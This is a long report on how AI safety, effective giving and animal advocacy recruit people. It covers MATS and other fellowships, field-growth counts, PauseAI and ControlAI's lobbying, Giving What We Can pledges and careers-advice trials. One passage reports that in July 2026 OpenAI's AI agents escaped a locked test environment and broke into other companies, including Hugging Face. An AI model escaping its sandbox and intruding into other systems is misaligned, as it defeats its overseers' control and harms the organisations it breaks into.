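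In late 2025 MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. The 123 who replied were probably more successful than the rest. Of these, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Contacts and credentials together came up more than twice as often as skill. They are just as useful to someone looking for work, but the field gains less from them, because a good reference may only decide which of two capable people gets a job that somebody would have filled anyway. Still, an employer with 300 applications needs some way to tell who can do the work, and three months with a mentor is better evidence than a written application.

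### From a reading group to running the programme

Ryan Kidd, who now co-leads MATS, went through most of these steps. While doing a physics doctorate at the University of Queensland, he helped run the EA group there. His interest had moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter, and *The Precipice* then convinced him that AI was the most urgent of these risks.

He took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, then applied to two research centres, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, but both turned him down. He joined the MATS pilot, which began with an online reading group, and flew from Australia to Berkeley for Icecone, an invitation-only workshop in winter 2022. There he met researchers, funders and several future colleagues. During his research project he sent one of the MATS organisers a document explaining how he would improve the programme.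 The organisers invited him to help run it, and he has led it with Christian Smith since late 2022.

Kidd ranked seven influences on his career, with the EA group first and the MATS research project last. His unsuccessful application to the Center on Long-Term Risk came sixth, because it had introduced him to ideas he still uses. He ranked the programme that most obviously launched his career below the people and books that had led him to apply.

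People in the field often describe a ladder that goes from BlueDot to ARENA, then SPAR, MATS and a junior research job, but few seem to climb all of it. Among 647 current and former participants in nine of the more advanced fellowships, including MATS, only 12.4% had done another fellowship first, and 11.1% did another afterwards. This is encouraging for outsiders, because the later programmes accept people who haven't done all the earlier ones.

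Bergal acknowledges cherry-picking Kidd, Nanda and the others because they had succeeded. Other people take longer or never enter the field. Davidson (2026) had run a system for testing product changes at the travel company Expedia Group, where staff might run more than 500 experiments at once. He first planned to move into clean energy. A careers bootcamp from CEA and courses from BlueDot persuaded him to aim for AI safety, preferably testing AI models, which seemed close to his old job. In August 2026 he was still taking a technical course to fill gaps in his knowledge, and clean energy was his second choice.

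### Policy fellowships and shared offices

Policy fellowships teach less programming and focus more on contacts, because much of the work depends on knowing how a government or company makes decisions. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) both run fellowships, and the IAPS one lasts three months. The Tarbell Fellowship trains journalists to report on AI and pays them a stipend while they work in newsrooms. It is unusual because it creates new openings for writers, who would otherwise compete for the few communications jobs at existing organisations.

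Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants in AI governance at Coefficient Giving, did two of these fellowships. Friends in the Oxford EA group had argued with her about AI until she took it seriously, perhaps six months sooner than she would have alone. One of them told her to apply for ERA, a summer research fellowship. She later did GovAI's fellowship and found it more useful because she met more people and had time to learn what they worked on.

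Shared offices allow such meetings all year. Constellation, in Berkeley, gives desks to several AI safety organisations and to independent researchers, and runs a fellowship, a visitor programme and occasional workshops. LISA is a similar office in London. A junior researcher in one of these buildings can ask an expert a question over lunch, and an employer can get to know someone before there is a vacancy. The effect of these offices is very hard to estimate because the people who get desks are already well connected.

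### A thousand workers and who pays to train them

The newest organisation-by-organisation count of the field is still *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, whose total nearly tripled in three years.

| Full-time equivalents | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Other work, such as policy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

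80,000 Hours estimates that the field has grown by 3,000% since 2017. This is probably too high, because its early figure seems to include only researchers, while its later one includes everybody. Going from the 30 researchers Todd counted in 2017 to 600 technical staff in 2025 would be a twentyfold increase, which is still large.

Much of the published research now comes from outside the organisations that such a count would list. In one database of papers on the safety of advanced AI, five of the nine papers from 2019 were linked to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and the line between safety and neighbouring subjects is blurry, so the exact figures don't mean much. But a fall from more than half to less than a sixth is too large to be only a sorting error. Many of the thousands of scientists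 who study AI have started to work on safety without taking a course, so the training programmes account for only part of the field's growth.

Most of the programmes depend on one funder, Coefficient Giving. Its capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, about 14 times what the AI safety field was expected to spend in 2017. The largest recipients include MATS, Constellation, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours, but also CEA, so not all of the money went to AI safety training. The team's 11 staff are a third of the people who make AI grants at Coefficient Giving.

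Bergal once split her time between this team and technical research grants, then moved to this team entirely because she thought recruitment and training did several times more good. She now thinks opportunities in technical research have improved a lot since 2021, but still considers training badly underrated. She has seen more of the evidence than almost anyone, but she is also judging grants her own team made.

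### Too many researchers in training, too few people to manage them

Kairos and Constellation estimate that about 2,000 people will go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and about 300 through all other AI safety fellowships. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (Topaz, agucova and Bates, 2026) counts over 20 research fellowships and roughly seven others. It uses "generalists" to mean people who run programmes, manage staff, recruit, make grants or start organisations. It says that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while another vacancy may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the basic requirements.

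One round of the IAPS fellowship drew thousands of applications. IAPS was looking for someone to help run the fellowship at the same time, and heard from only a few qualified people. Constellation was also looking for a new chief executive when Bergal wrote in early 2026.

The programmes have helped to create this imbalance. A fellowship gives a researcher a mentor, a paper and a line on the CV. People who could manage a team well have no equivalent, so it makes sense for them to apply for a research fellowship, and after three months of research they are likely to look for a research job. 80,000 Hours adds that running a training programme usually pays less than technical work and impresses outsiders less than a job in a senator's office. A comment under Bergal's post suggested that a funder insure people against failure by promising $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years to anyone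 who tried to start such a programme, failed and couldn't find another decent job. The commenter expected this to cost little because most people would soon find work.

But the shortage depends partly on what employers will accept. Topaz and colleagues count applicants as qualified only if they are competent, know a good deal about AI safety and strongly share its aims. People who have spent 15 years managing hospitals or charities will usually not know enough about AI safety. *AI safety is maturing*, which draws on eight conversations and written replies from people who run AI safety organisations, suggests that such outsiders also struggle to be noticed. Most hiring went through personal connections, and employers who had always worked in EA or AI safety found it hard to judge experience in government or business. AI-written applications had made open recruitment less useful. An EA fellowship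 was no longer a reliable sign that someone shared the field's aims, and no new credential had replaced it.

Several of those interviewed thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most such jobs within weeks, while a young enthusiast would need years to acquire the professional's judgement. If so, the field should hire experienced people, such as hospital managers, and give them reading on AI safety. A commenter who had run an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted this. He thought nobody could learn in weeks how differently people in the field see the problem unless someone spent a lot of time teaching them, and that an organisation could never safely promote an employee who didn't understand the strategy. This might not matter for an accountant who is happy to stay in that role, but an operations manager in a team of six soon ends up making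 decisions about strategy.

The person who runs one careers bootcamp was surprised to read that experienced professionals were scarce, because the bootcamp had plenty of them looking for work in AI safety. One small, established research organisation told the interviewers that it had no shortage, having recently filled its operations job through a referral. With so few interviews, it is hard to say how common either experience is, but they suggest that part of the problem is a lack of introductions between employers and candidates, which would be much easier to fix than a lack of capable people.

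Constellation and Kairos responded with the Generator Residency, a three-month programme in summer 2026 for 15 to 30 people. Residents pitched a project, such as a conference or a recruiting service for small organisations, and then got a budget for it. The two organisations hoped that most residents who wanted a job would have one within a year. Even 30 residents is a small number compared with 2,000 research fellows. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* said that publicity had concentrated on organisers of EA and AI safety groups. These organisers are easy to reach and know the subject, but few have 15 years of management experience.

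### Whether there is time to train anyone

Progress in AI may also change which training is worth paying for. One commenter on Bergal's post expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028. If so, the commenter argued, perhaps half of the people who started learning AI safety research in the following year would never catch up with AI, and programmes should spend less on beginners. Topaz and colleagues made a related argument for training managers and founders, whose work they think AI will take longer to automate.

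Bergal replied that newcomers, including some university students, often start doing useful work in less than a year. She accepted the argument mainly for programmes aimed at secondary schools. Another commenter had seen school students contribute within a year. These are the fast cases, and the slow ones matter just as much when deciding whether to fund a beginner. Policy and communications work is less exposed to the problem, because a person who can explain AI risk to a minister is still useful after AI can write better code than they can.

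Another commenter had met dozens of people who felt pressure to work on AI whatever their experience, and asked why someone who had spent a decade feeding the homeless should give that up. Kairos replied that it uses its rejection letters to try to steer people towards other work when they seem better suited to it, without discouraging capable applicants who merely lack confidence, though it is difficult to do both in one letter. Kairos also mentioned two public health doctors who had moved to AI risk and were, it said, doing exceptional work. Two cases are too few to judge whether other doctors should do the same.

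### Recruits who go to AI companies

The most serious objection to these programmes is that they supply staff to the companies building the technology they were set up to make safe. MATS teaches machine learning, introduces fellows to mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gives them a credential those companies recognise. Kidd had responded to this criticism by May 2023, in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. Critics had also complained that such programmes trained more researchers than there were jobs for and filled the field with naive people who deferred too much to others.

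The available counts show few alumni working on "capabilities", meaning work to make AI more powerful. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, three alumni put themselves in that category. Two were on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model, though one also worked on alignment. The third was helping start-ups meant to improve safety. Another person looked up the 647 participants in nine fellowships and made a quick estimate, based partly on judgement, that about 30 (4.5%) worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. A commenter on Bergal's post who called MATS graduates "our alumni" gave a higher figure of one person in capabilities for every eight in safety.

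Whether one in eight is too many depends on how much each person adds. Another commenter illustrated this with invented numbers, assuming 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If MATS trained 1,000 people and one went into capabilities for every eight in safety, safety would gain 889 people and grow by 89%, while capabilities would gain 111 and grow by about 1%. If percentage growth is what matters, a programme would break even when it sent ten people into capabilities for each one in safety, a far higher proportion than MATS sends. The commenter who gave the one-in-eight figure thought even 100 to one might be neutral, but that would need some further reason to think that an extra capabilities researcher hardly matters.

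The calculation assumes that safety research doesn't itself speed up AI. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that a method that makes today's models follow instructions reliably also makes them easier to sell, and may not work on far more capable models. Job titles don't show how many of the 889 safety researchers mainly help companies release products sooner, but if half do, the comparison looks much less favourable.

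A commenter, apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, proposed a different test, based on where a programme puts people and what they then have reason to do. He thought programmes were likely to be harmful if they mostly sent people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or becoming more powerful themselves, and very good if they put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. He didn't claim the test was complete, but he was confident that he could predict which kinds of programme would turn out badly. By this test, a fellow joining a company's safety team is a worrying result, though MATS would count it as a success.

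Another critic argued that recruitment might have done more harm than good overall. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all owe something to people who worried early about AI, so if recruitment gets credit for the safety field, perhaps it should also take the blame for the companies. Habryka thought this plausible but not obvious, since anyone who blames the movement for the companies also has to credit it with being one of the few places people now turn to for ideas about what to do. Bergal similarly thinks that without the movement, the world would have faced powerful AI somewhat later but much less prepared. She adds that with so much money now going into AI, a few extra recruits can hardly speed it up.

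Holden Karnofsky, who had left Open Philanthropy and was working at Anthropic by then, argued for working inside AI companies. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that if everyone worried about AI risk left the field, progress would slow only slightly, because plenty of others want to race and would take their places. In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith also left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained that he would help design Claude's character, work that can hardly be done from outside the company.

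Karnofsky's argument is a strong reply to the idea that safety-minded people could stop AI by resigning, but a weaker defence of recruitment. If others would readily replace them in ordinary jobs, they can do good inside AI companies only through work their replacements wouldn't do. Carlsmith's job may involve such work, but that would be harder to argue for a MATS graduate on a pretraining team.

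The companies may soon gain influence through donations as well. One commenter expected people who have made money at Anthropic to donate large sums to AI safety, and therefore argued for training people now, before the money arrives. Todd made much the same argument in 2021, when the new fortune was FTX's. Anthropic's business is very different, but people in a field that depends on Anthropic's shareholders will find it harder to tell recruits not to work there.

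## Public campaigns about AI risk, 2023–2026

Training programmes look for the few thousand people who might do AI safety work. From 2023, part of the field also tried to reach voters and lawmakers, a break with its earlier habits. The organisers of the 2015 Puerto Rico conference had kept journalists out so that scientists could talk freely, and CEA had warned in its fidelity model that mass publicity distorts ideas.

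Two open letters began the shift to public campaigning. The first, in March 2023, called for a six-month pause in AI development, but no pause followed. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed it. The statement was easy to sign and to ignore because it didn't commit them to any policy.

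In the May statement, people building AI publicly agreed that it might wipe out humanity. This was a major success for quiet persuasion, but they kept building it. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* attributes this to competition among companies and countries that all want to be first, rather than to a shortage of worried experts. Andrea (2026), writing for the campaign group ControlAI, added that hardly anyone had been telling lawmakers directly about the risk of extinction.

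### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as a server on the chat platform Discord. Its supporters want a binding treaty to halt development of the most advanced general-purpose AI until people know how to keep it under control. They ask the public to join local groups, write to politicians and march.

Two of its organisers, da Rui and Fournes, imagine a member of the European Parliament in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* to explain why a movement is needed. She hears an excellent briefing on AI risk and believes it, but does nothing because no voter has ever written to her about it and the industry would fight back. They met a real example in February 2026, when the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support.

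PauseAI tries to grow by having each organiser train the next ones. Da Rui and Fournes cite a study of Freedom Summer, a high-risk American civil rights campaign. All the applicants already believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were going and some organising experience. If the same is true of AI activism, a local group that meets every month will produce more activists than a newspaper article that reaches far more people.

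By mid-2026 PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in total. It had groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people applied to volunteer each month. The French chapter had over 100 paying members. British politicians had signed an open letter from the UK chapter to the head of Google DeepMind, and 152 professors had signed a German statement calling for limits on AI. Protest attendance had also grown, though from almost nothing.

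| Protest | People | Source |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's first, May 2023 | a handful | da Rui and Fournes |
| London, February 2026 | about 300 | da Rui and Fournes |
| San Francisco, March 2026 | nearly 200 | Tech Newsday |
| London, November 2026 | "hundreds" | Anews |

The San Francisco march brought together several groups under the banner "Stop the AI Race", according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). PauseAI's supporters marched to Downing Street in November, but Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) gives too vague a count to show whether the movement had grown since February.

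### ControlAI's meetings with lawmakers

ControlAI first approached politicians rather than the public. Under its *Direct Institutional Plan*, staff try to meet everyone involved in making a country's laws, explain the risk of extinction without softening it, and ask each person to take a public position. The group wants a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and licensing for other advanced AI.

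ControlAI started lobbying in Britain in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, report that 125 lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026. About three staff did the British lobbying and held more than 160 meetings. Roughly half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a briefing.

The statement is milder than ControlAI's own aims, and a lawmaker can sign it without supporting any ban. Reusing the 2023 sentence, signatories note that Nobel laureates and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They say that superintelligent systems would compromise national security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

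The Torchbearer members compared the campaign with eight others and found it among the fastest. They declare a conflict of interest, because some ControlAI staff helped found their group. Their totals also combine different kinds of lawmaker, and counting only MPs changes the result. ControlAI's 125 lawmakers include 32 from the devolved legislatures and about 46 members of the House of Lords, which leaves roughly 46 MPs.

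| Campaign | All signatories per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from 2024 | 94 | about 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership, from 2011 | 87 | 87 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill, from 2020 | 45 | about 35 |

ControlAI's record is still good for a small team with an unfamiliar and alarming subject. The People's Pledge, by comparison, started with a well-connected director, a sympathetic press and 61% public support for a referendum. But ControlAI may slow down once it has met the politicians who are easiest to persuade, while Zero Hour's figure is an average over five and a half years.

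Signatures also led to some action in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. He later introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Bills of this type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

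ControlAI has used the same method abroad. One employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and the Canadian Parliament held hearings on superintelligence. In the United States, staff had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026.

### A scenario, a book and videos

Other projects explained the danger to the public. *AI 2027* tells a detailed story about how AI might overtake people within a few years. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, came out in September 2025 and argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. 80,000 Hours, which makes a video series called AI in Context, says that public communications projects such as *AI 2027* and its own videos are often the first thing people encounter about AI safety.

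In Cotton-Barratt's terms, a first encounter raises awareness but is weak evidence of inclination. A reader who finishes *AI 2027* has nothing to sign, and a viewer may just watch the next video. Sales and views are therefore poor measures of what these projects achieve. It would be more useful to know how many people later took a course, changed jobs or wrote to a politician.

ControlAI pairs its publicity with tools that help people contact their representatives. It has made 14 videos with online creators whose channels have more than 20 million subscribers in total, though many subscribers will not have watched. Andrea reports that over 30,000 people in Britain and America have used the tools to send more than 160,000 messages. Even if the videos prompted all of them to write, that would be about one person for every 670 subscribers.

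### The employees' letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

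A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies that build frontier models. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. By early August the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

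The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, though some headlines made the letter sound like a demand to slow down at once. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as being for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. OpenAI welcomed the idea and said that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, according to a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

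This letter is the best recent evidence for Belfield's argument that AI specialists can put pressure on their employers. The companies gave it at least verbal support within days, though they could do so partly because it did not yet require anything of them.

### From a hacking incident to bills in Congress

In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and wrote that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Amodei called for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that dozens of lawmakers were promoting proposals to regulate AI, and links their alarm mainly to the researcher's warning and the July attack.

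That makes it harder for campaigners to claim credit. Their best answer is that preparation determines how politicians respond to a shock. Da Rui and Fournes had argued that a movement has to exist before a crisis, much as neoliberals had their policies ready for the crises of the 1970s. Sobel already had his shutdown amendment when the attack happened, and he cited the attack in PoliticsHome to urge the House of Lords to take up the amendment. In the United States, Ted Lieu introduced a bill on 23 July to require developers to keep a way of shutting down their systems (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). He was the only sitting legislator the Torchbearer members could find who had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign.

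PauseAI was less well placed. In mid-2026 it expected its money to run out in October, just after the alarm in Congress.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reported that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the bill, but that it had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Landes' *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reported that the bill was still in committee.

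### Mass movement or expert influence

People who favour a mass movement think there is too little time to persuade decision-makers one by one, and that those already persuaded won't act without pressure from voters. People who favour expert influence fear that a mass movement will make AI safety partisan and change its message, and that advocates will lose access to companies and officials. Money is a small part of the disagreement, since PauseAI has spent about $200,000 a year, well under 1% of what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gives away.

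In Britain, meetings appear to have worked better for ControlAI than mass pressure, at least for winning a first group of supporters. Its subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced only five to ten of the 125 signatures, by the Torchbearer estimate. But emails take very little staff time, and some may have made politicians more willing to meet. Passing a law also takes much more than signatures. Of the eight campaigns in the comparison, the two that the Torchbearer members credit with changing the law or the constitution both built wide public support. One of them, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs before Britain passed its Climate Change Act in 2008.

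Polarisation is a real danger. 80,000 Hours mentions the criticism that AI safety has already become associated with liberal politics. Sanders and Casar, both on the Democratic left, lead the push for a ban, and Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Trump can veto any ban that the new Congress passes. But shutdown powers and audits seem to divide the parties less than a ban does. Lieu's bill has a Republican co-sponsor, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley is investigating OpenAI over the attack.

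Distortion has also begun. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances against AI. PauseAI organised the February march in London with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with present harms. Pull the Plug then called its own march for 5 December 2026, and the sign-up page lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage, but not extinction. Da Rui and Fournes hope to prevent drift with a charter and a brand licence that they can withdraw from a chapter, but these give them no control over allies.

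Expert campaigns can also fail to get their message across. Luciana Berger, who leads ControlAI's British campaign, told Fortune (2026) that the country was being left behind in AI development and relied completely on American and Chinese models. A minister could take that as a reason to build more powerful AI at home.

Violence would do the most damage to these campaigns. After somebody tried to firebomb Altman's house in April 2026, PauseAI confirmed that the suspect had joined its server two years earlier, though it said none of his 34 messages explicitly called for violence. Elmore, of the separate organisation PauseAI US, was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, but ended up answering questions about the attack instead (Fortune (2026)).

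A mass movement may form whether or not the AI safety community takes part. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions founded Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026. In October it organised walkouts in 50 American cities and campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. Only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, some with signs about water and data centres (KQED, *Freeze AI Now*, 2026). The prospect of such a movement strengthens the case for AI safety people to take part, because if they stay away, others will decide what the crowds ask for. It also means that a group as small as PauseAI can't expect to steer the crowds.

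### What polls and experiments could settle

PauseAI says that most people want AI to slow down and that 86% of AI researchers think the problem of controlling it is real and important. Even if both claims are right, they don't show that voters would support a pause because of the risk of extinction. Andrea says most of the public still doesn't know about that risk. If so, many people who want slower AI must have other reasons, such as concern about their jobs or electricity bills.

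Landes, citing a count by Tom's Hardware, reports that American communities voted on about 45 measures concerning data centres in the November elections and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Voters mostly worried about bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Compared with a poll, these votes are better evidence that people will act on their dislike of the AI industry, but they are weak evidence of support for a treaty on superintelligence.

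PauseAI has started to use such concerns to draw people in. Its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" begins with employment and moves on to catastrophe. Its organisers also say that people who joined the February march because of present harms came to support a pause on their own at the assembly afterwards. But people willing to spend a Saturday marching against AI companies are unusually likely to support a pause. A fair experiment would show randomly chosen members of the public a message about either jobs or extinction, then check months later what they supported and whether they had acted on it.

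Campaigners could similarly test whether pressure on lawmakers works. ControlAI could ask its subscribers to write to a random half of the politicians it was about to brief, then compare how many in each half signed. With 80 politicians in each half, and about 50% usually signing, the letters would have to raise that rate to around 70% for the test to detect their effect reliably.

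## Recruiting donors, animal advocates and charity founders, 2009–2026

Recruiters for effective giving, animal welfare and charity founding can see more of their results than recruiters for AI safety can. PauseAI can't easily tell whether a new supporter makes AI any safer. It is much easier to check whether a donor gave money, a supermarket stopped selling eggs from caged hens, or a new charity treated anyone. Recruiters in these three areas still have to work out how much would have happened without them.

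### More than 11,000 pledges

Giving What We Can started with 23 members in 2009. Its 300th member joined in January 2013, and it had more than 7,000 members by March 2022, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* (2022). Membership reached 10,000 in August 2025, according to Giving What We Can's *August News* (2025). A year later, Giving What We Can's *The 🔸10% Pledge* listed 11,153 members, and Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) reported almost 11,500 at the end of November 2026.

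About 600 people signed the pledge in 2023 and 900 in 2024. Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* attributes the slow period partly to slower growth in EA and partly to the organisation not prioritising pledges until early 2024. Klijnstra, of Giving What We Can, reports 1,080 new pledges for 2025 and a target of about 1,500 for 2026. The total rose by about 1,150 in the year to August 2026 and by roughly 350 in the next three and a half months, so the target seems unachievable unless December is unusually busy.

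Anyone with an income can take the Giving What We Can pledge, whereas MATS turns most applicants away. But Giving What We Can still finds many of its members through EA. Its *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) attributes about 30% of new pledges in 2025 to booths at EA conferences and partnerships with other organisations. At the San Francisco conference in early 2026, 50 people signed on a single Sunday, compared with 23 during the whole 2016 conference. Asking people in person seems to work, at least with people who have already chosen to attend an EA conference.

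### How many pledgers keep giving

Nobody enforces the pledge, and members don't have to report their gifts. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, studied the gifts that members did record. About 59% recorded one in their first year. The share then fell quickly before levelling off at about 28%, and Whitfield fitted a curve to it:

*share recording a gift = 27.8% + (59.4% − 27.8%) × 0.52^t*

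Here *t* is the number of years since the pledge. The curve gives 44% after one year and 36% after two.

A few long-standing members of Giving What We Can say they keep the pledge but have never got round to reporting their donations. But when the organization surveyed people who don't record gifts, it found no meaningful sign that most of them were donating. If it has donation records for about 30% of its 11,500 members, that is roughly 3,400 people.

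Giving What We Can members who record their gifts give about $8,500 a year on average. Whitfield used this figure to estimate how much the organization adds to charitable giving when one more person signs its pledge.

| Step | Amount per pledge |
|---|---|
| Recorded gifts over 35 years, until retirement | $88,200 |
| After discounting later gifts by 3.5% a year | $53,400 |
| After adding 14% for gifts that members don't record | $61,000 |
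| Counting only the 77% that goes to highly effective charities | $47,200 |
| Counting only the 33% that members would not have given anyway | $15,400 |

More pessimistic assumptions give about $6,000. The previous evaluation gave $24,000 in the same dollars, and Whitfield attributes the drop mainly to better data and methods.

The $15,000 figure depends heavily on the flat end of the curve, because the records cover only ten years and about two-thirds of the $88,200 comes from the 25 years after that. If 3% of the remaining givers dropped out each year after the tenth, the $88,200 would fall by about a fifth, to $70,000. But people who stay may give more as their incomes rise. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that members left faster than expected and that those who stayed gave more over time. Its estimate remained at about $15,000.

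The same evaluation more than doubled its estimate for a trial pledge, to $5,000. In a trial, people choose how much to give and for how long. Those who go on to take the full pledge are much more likely to keep it, which may be because people who dislike giving find out during the trial.

Giving What We Can also estimates that each dollar it spent brought effective charities an extra $30 in 2020–2022, $6 in 2023–2024 and $7 in 2025. Most of the fall is real, since annual costs rose to about two and a half times their earlier level while pledges slowed. If all the pessimistic assumptions were right, the 2023–2024 figure would be $0.90, but Whitfield thinks that very unlikely. An outside estimate, *GWWC's giving multiplier*, put the return on each additional dollar of funding in 2025 at about $13, with a lot of uncertainty.

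### Donors who never pledge, and a few who became very rich

Most effective giving happens outside the Giving What We Can pledge. MacAskill said in early 2026 that effective giving had grown by about 40% in a year, to nearly $2 billion, based on an unfinished estimate by Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can. Donors and pledgers record about $80 million a year with that organisation, or 4% of the total. Coefficient Giving alone directs far more, so the total can grow by 40% with few new donors.

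Other fundraisers ask for donations without a lifelong promise. The Life You Can Save (2026) raised $24 million in 2025 from over 2,500 donors, 18% more than the year before. National organisations, such as Effektiv Spenden in Germany and Gi Effektivt in Norway, collect money for similar charities in the local language. Giving What We Can concentrates on Britain and the United States and runs a yearly summit for the other groups. Donors to these organisations don't need any interest in EA as a movement. More than 100,000 people have given to the most effective global health charities since 2015.

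An average of $15,000 is also a poor guide when a few members become extremely rich. Dario Amodei signed the pledge as a student in 2010. Two other Anthropic founders have signed it, and Infobae cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that found at least 50 current and former Anthropic staff among the signatories. The company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the price set for its stock market debut in November 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. One per cent of that would be almost twice the $568 million that Giving What We Can's community had moved in total by June 2026, according to the organisation's *A powerful community of effective givers*.

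However, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the founders' promise is voluntary and can be revoked. The promise also has no timetable. It is also unclear how much credit recruiters deserve, because Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan were already discussing which charities do the most good when they were doctoral students. Sam Bankman-Fried had signed the pledge too, as member number 1,888, but Giving What We Can later removed his name from its public list.

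### From leaflets to paid animal campaigners

People had organised for animals long before EA. EA mainly brought money and a habit of comparing results. Animal Charity Evaluators recommends charities to donors, much as GiveWell does for global health, and Open Philanthropy funded existing groups as well as new ones.

Volunteers often handed out leaflets, hoping that some people who took one would eat less meat. It was hard to find out whether they did, because studies mostly had to ask people what they had eaten since, and people forget or give the answer they think the researcher wants. The studies produced no reliable estimate of how much leaflets helped.

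The results of a campaign against a company are easier to check. If a restaurant chain promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens, campaigners can see whether it keeps the promise, and the change affects all its customers without anyone having to persuade them. Lewis Bollard, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for farm animals, promoted and funded such campaigns, and almost all the major American fast-food chains and retailers made the promise. By MacAskill's figures, the share of American hens living outside cages rose from 10% in 2012 to 46% in 2025, which spares around 100 million hens a year from cages. State laws against cages also contributed to this rise.

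These campaigns need negotiators, managers and fundraisers more than they need large numbers of volunteers. In 2019 Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, recommended creating an organisation to find such staff and then launched Animal Advocacy Careers. For the vacancies that were hardest to fill, the new organisation planned to look for people with the right expertise but little involvement in effective animal advocacy. AI safety organisations have been slower to hire such outsiders. After five years, Animal Advocacy Careers reported that it had filled 105 roles, though employers would presumably have filled some of them anyway.

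### Two trials of careers advice

Animal Advocacy Careers also tested its services by randomly choosing who received them, which recruiters in these movements rarely do. It ran two trials, one of a careers call and one of an online course on helping animals effectively and planning a career. Applicants who weren't chosen served as the control group.

| | Careers call | Online course |
|---|---|---|
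| Length | about 1 hour | about 9 weeks |
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Offered a place | 68 | 161 |
| Took part | 62 | 120 did at least a tenth, 42 finished |
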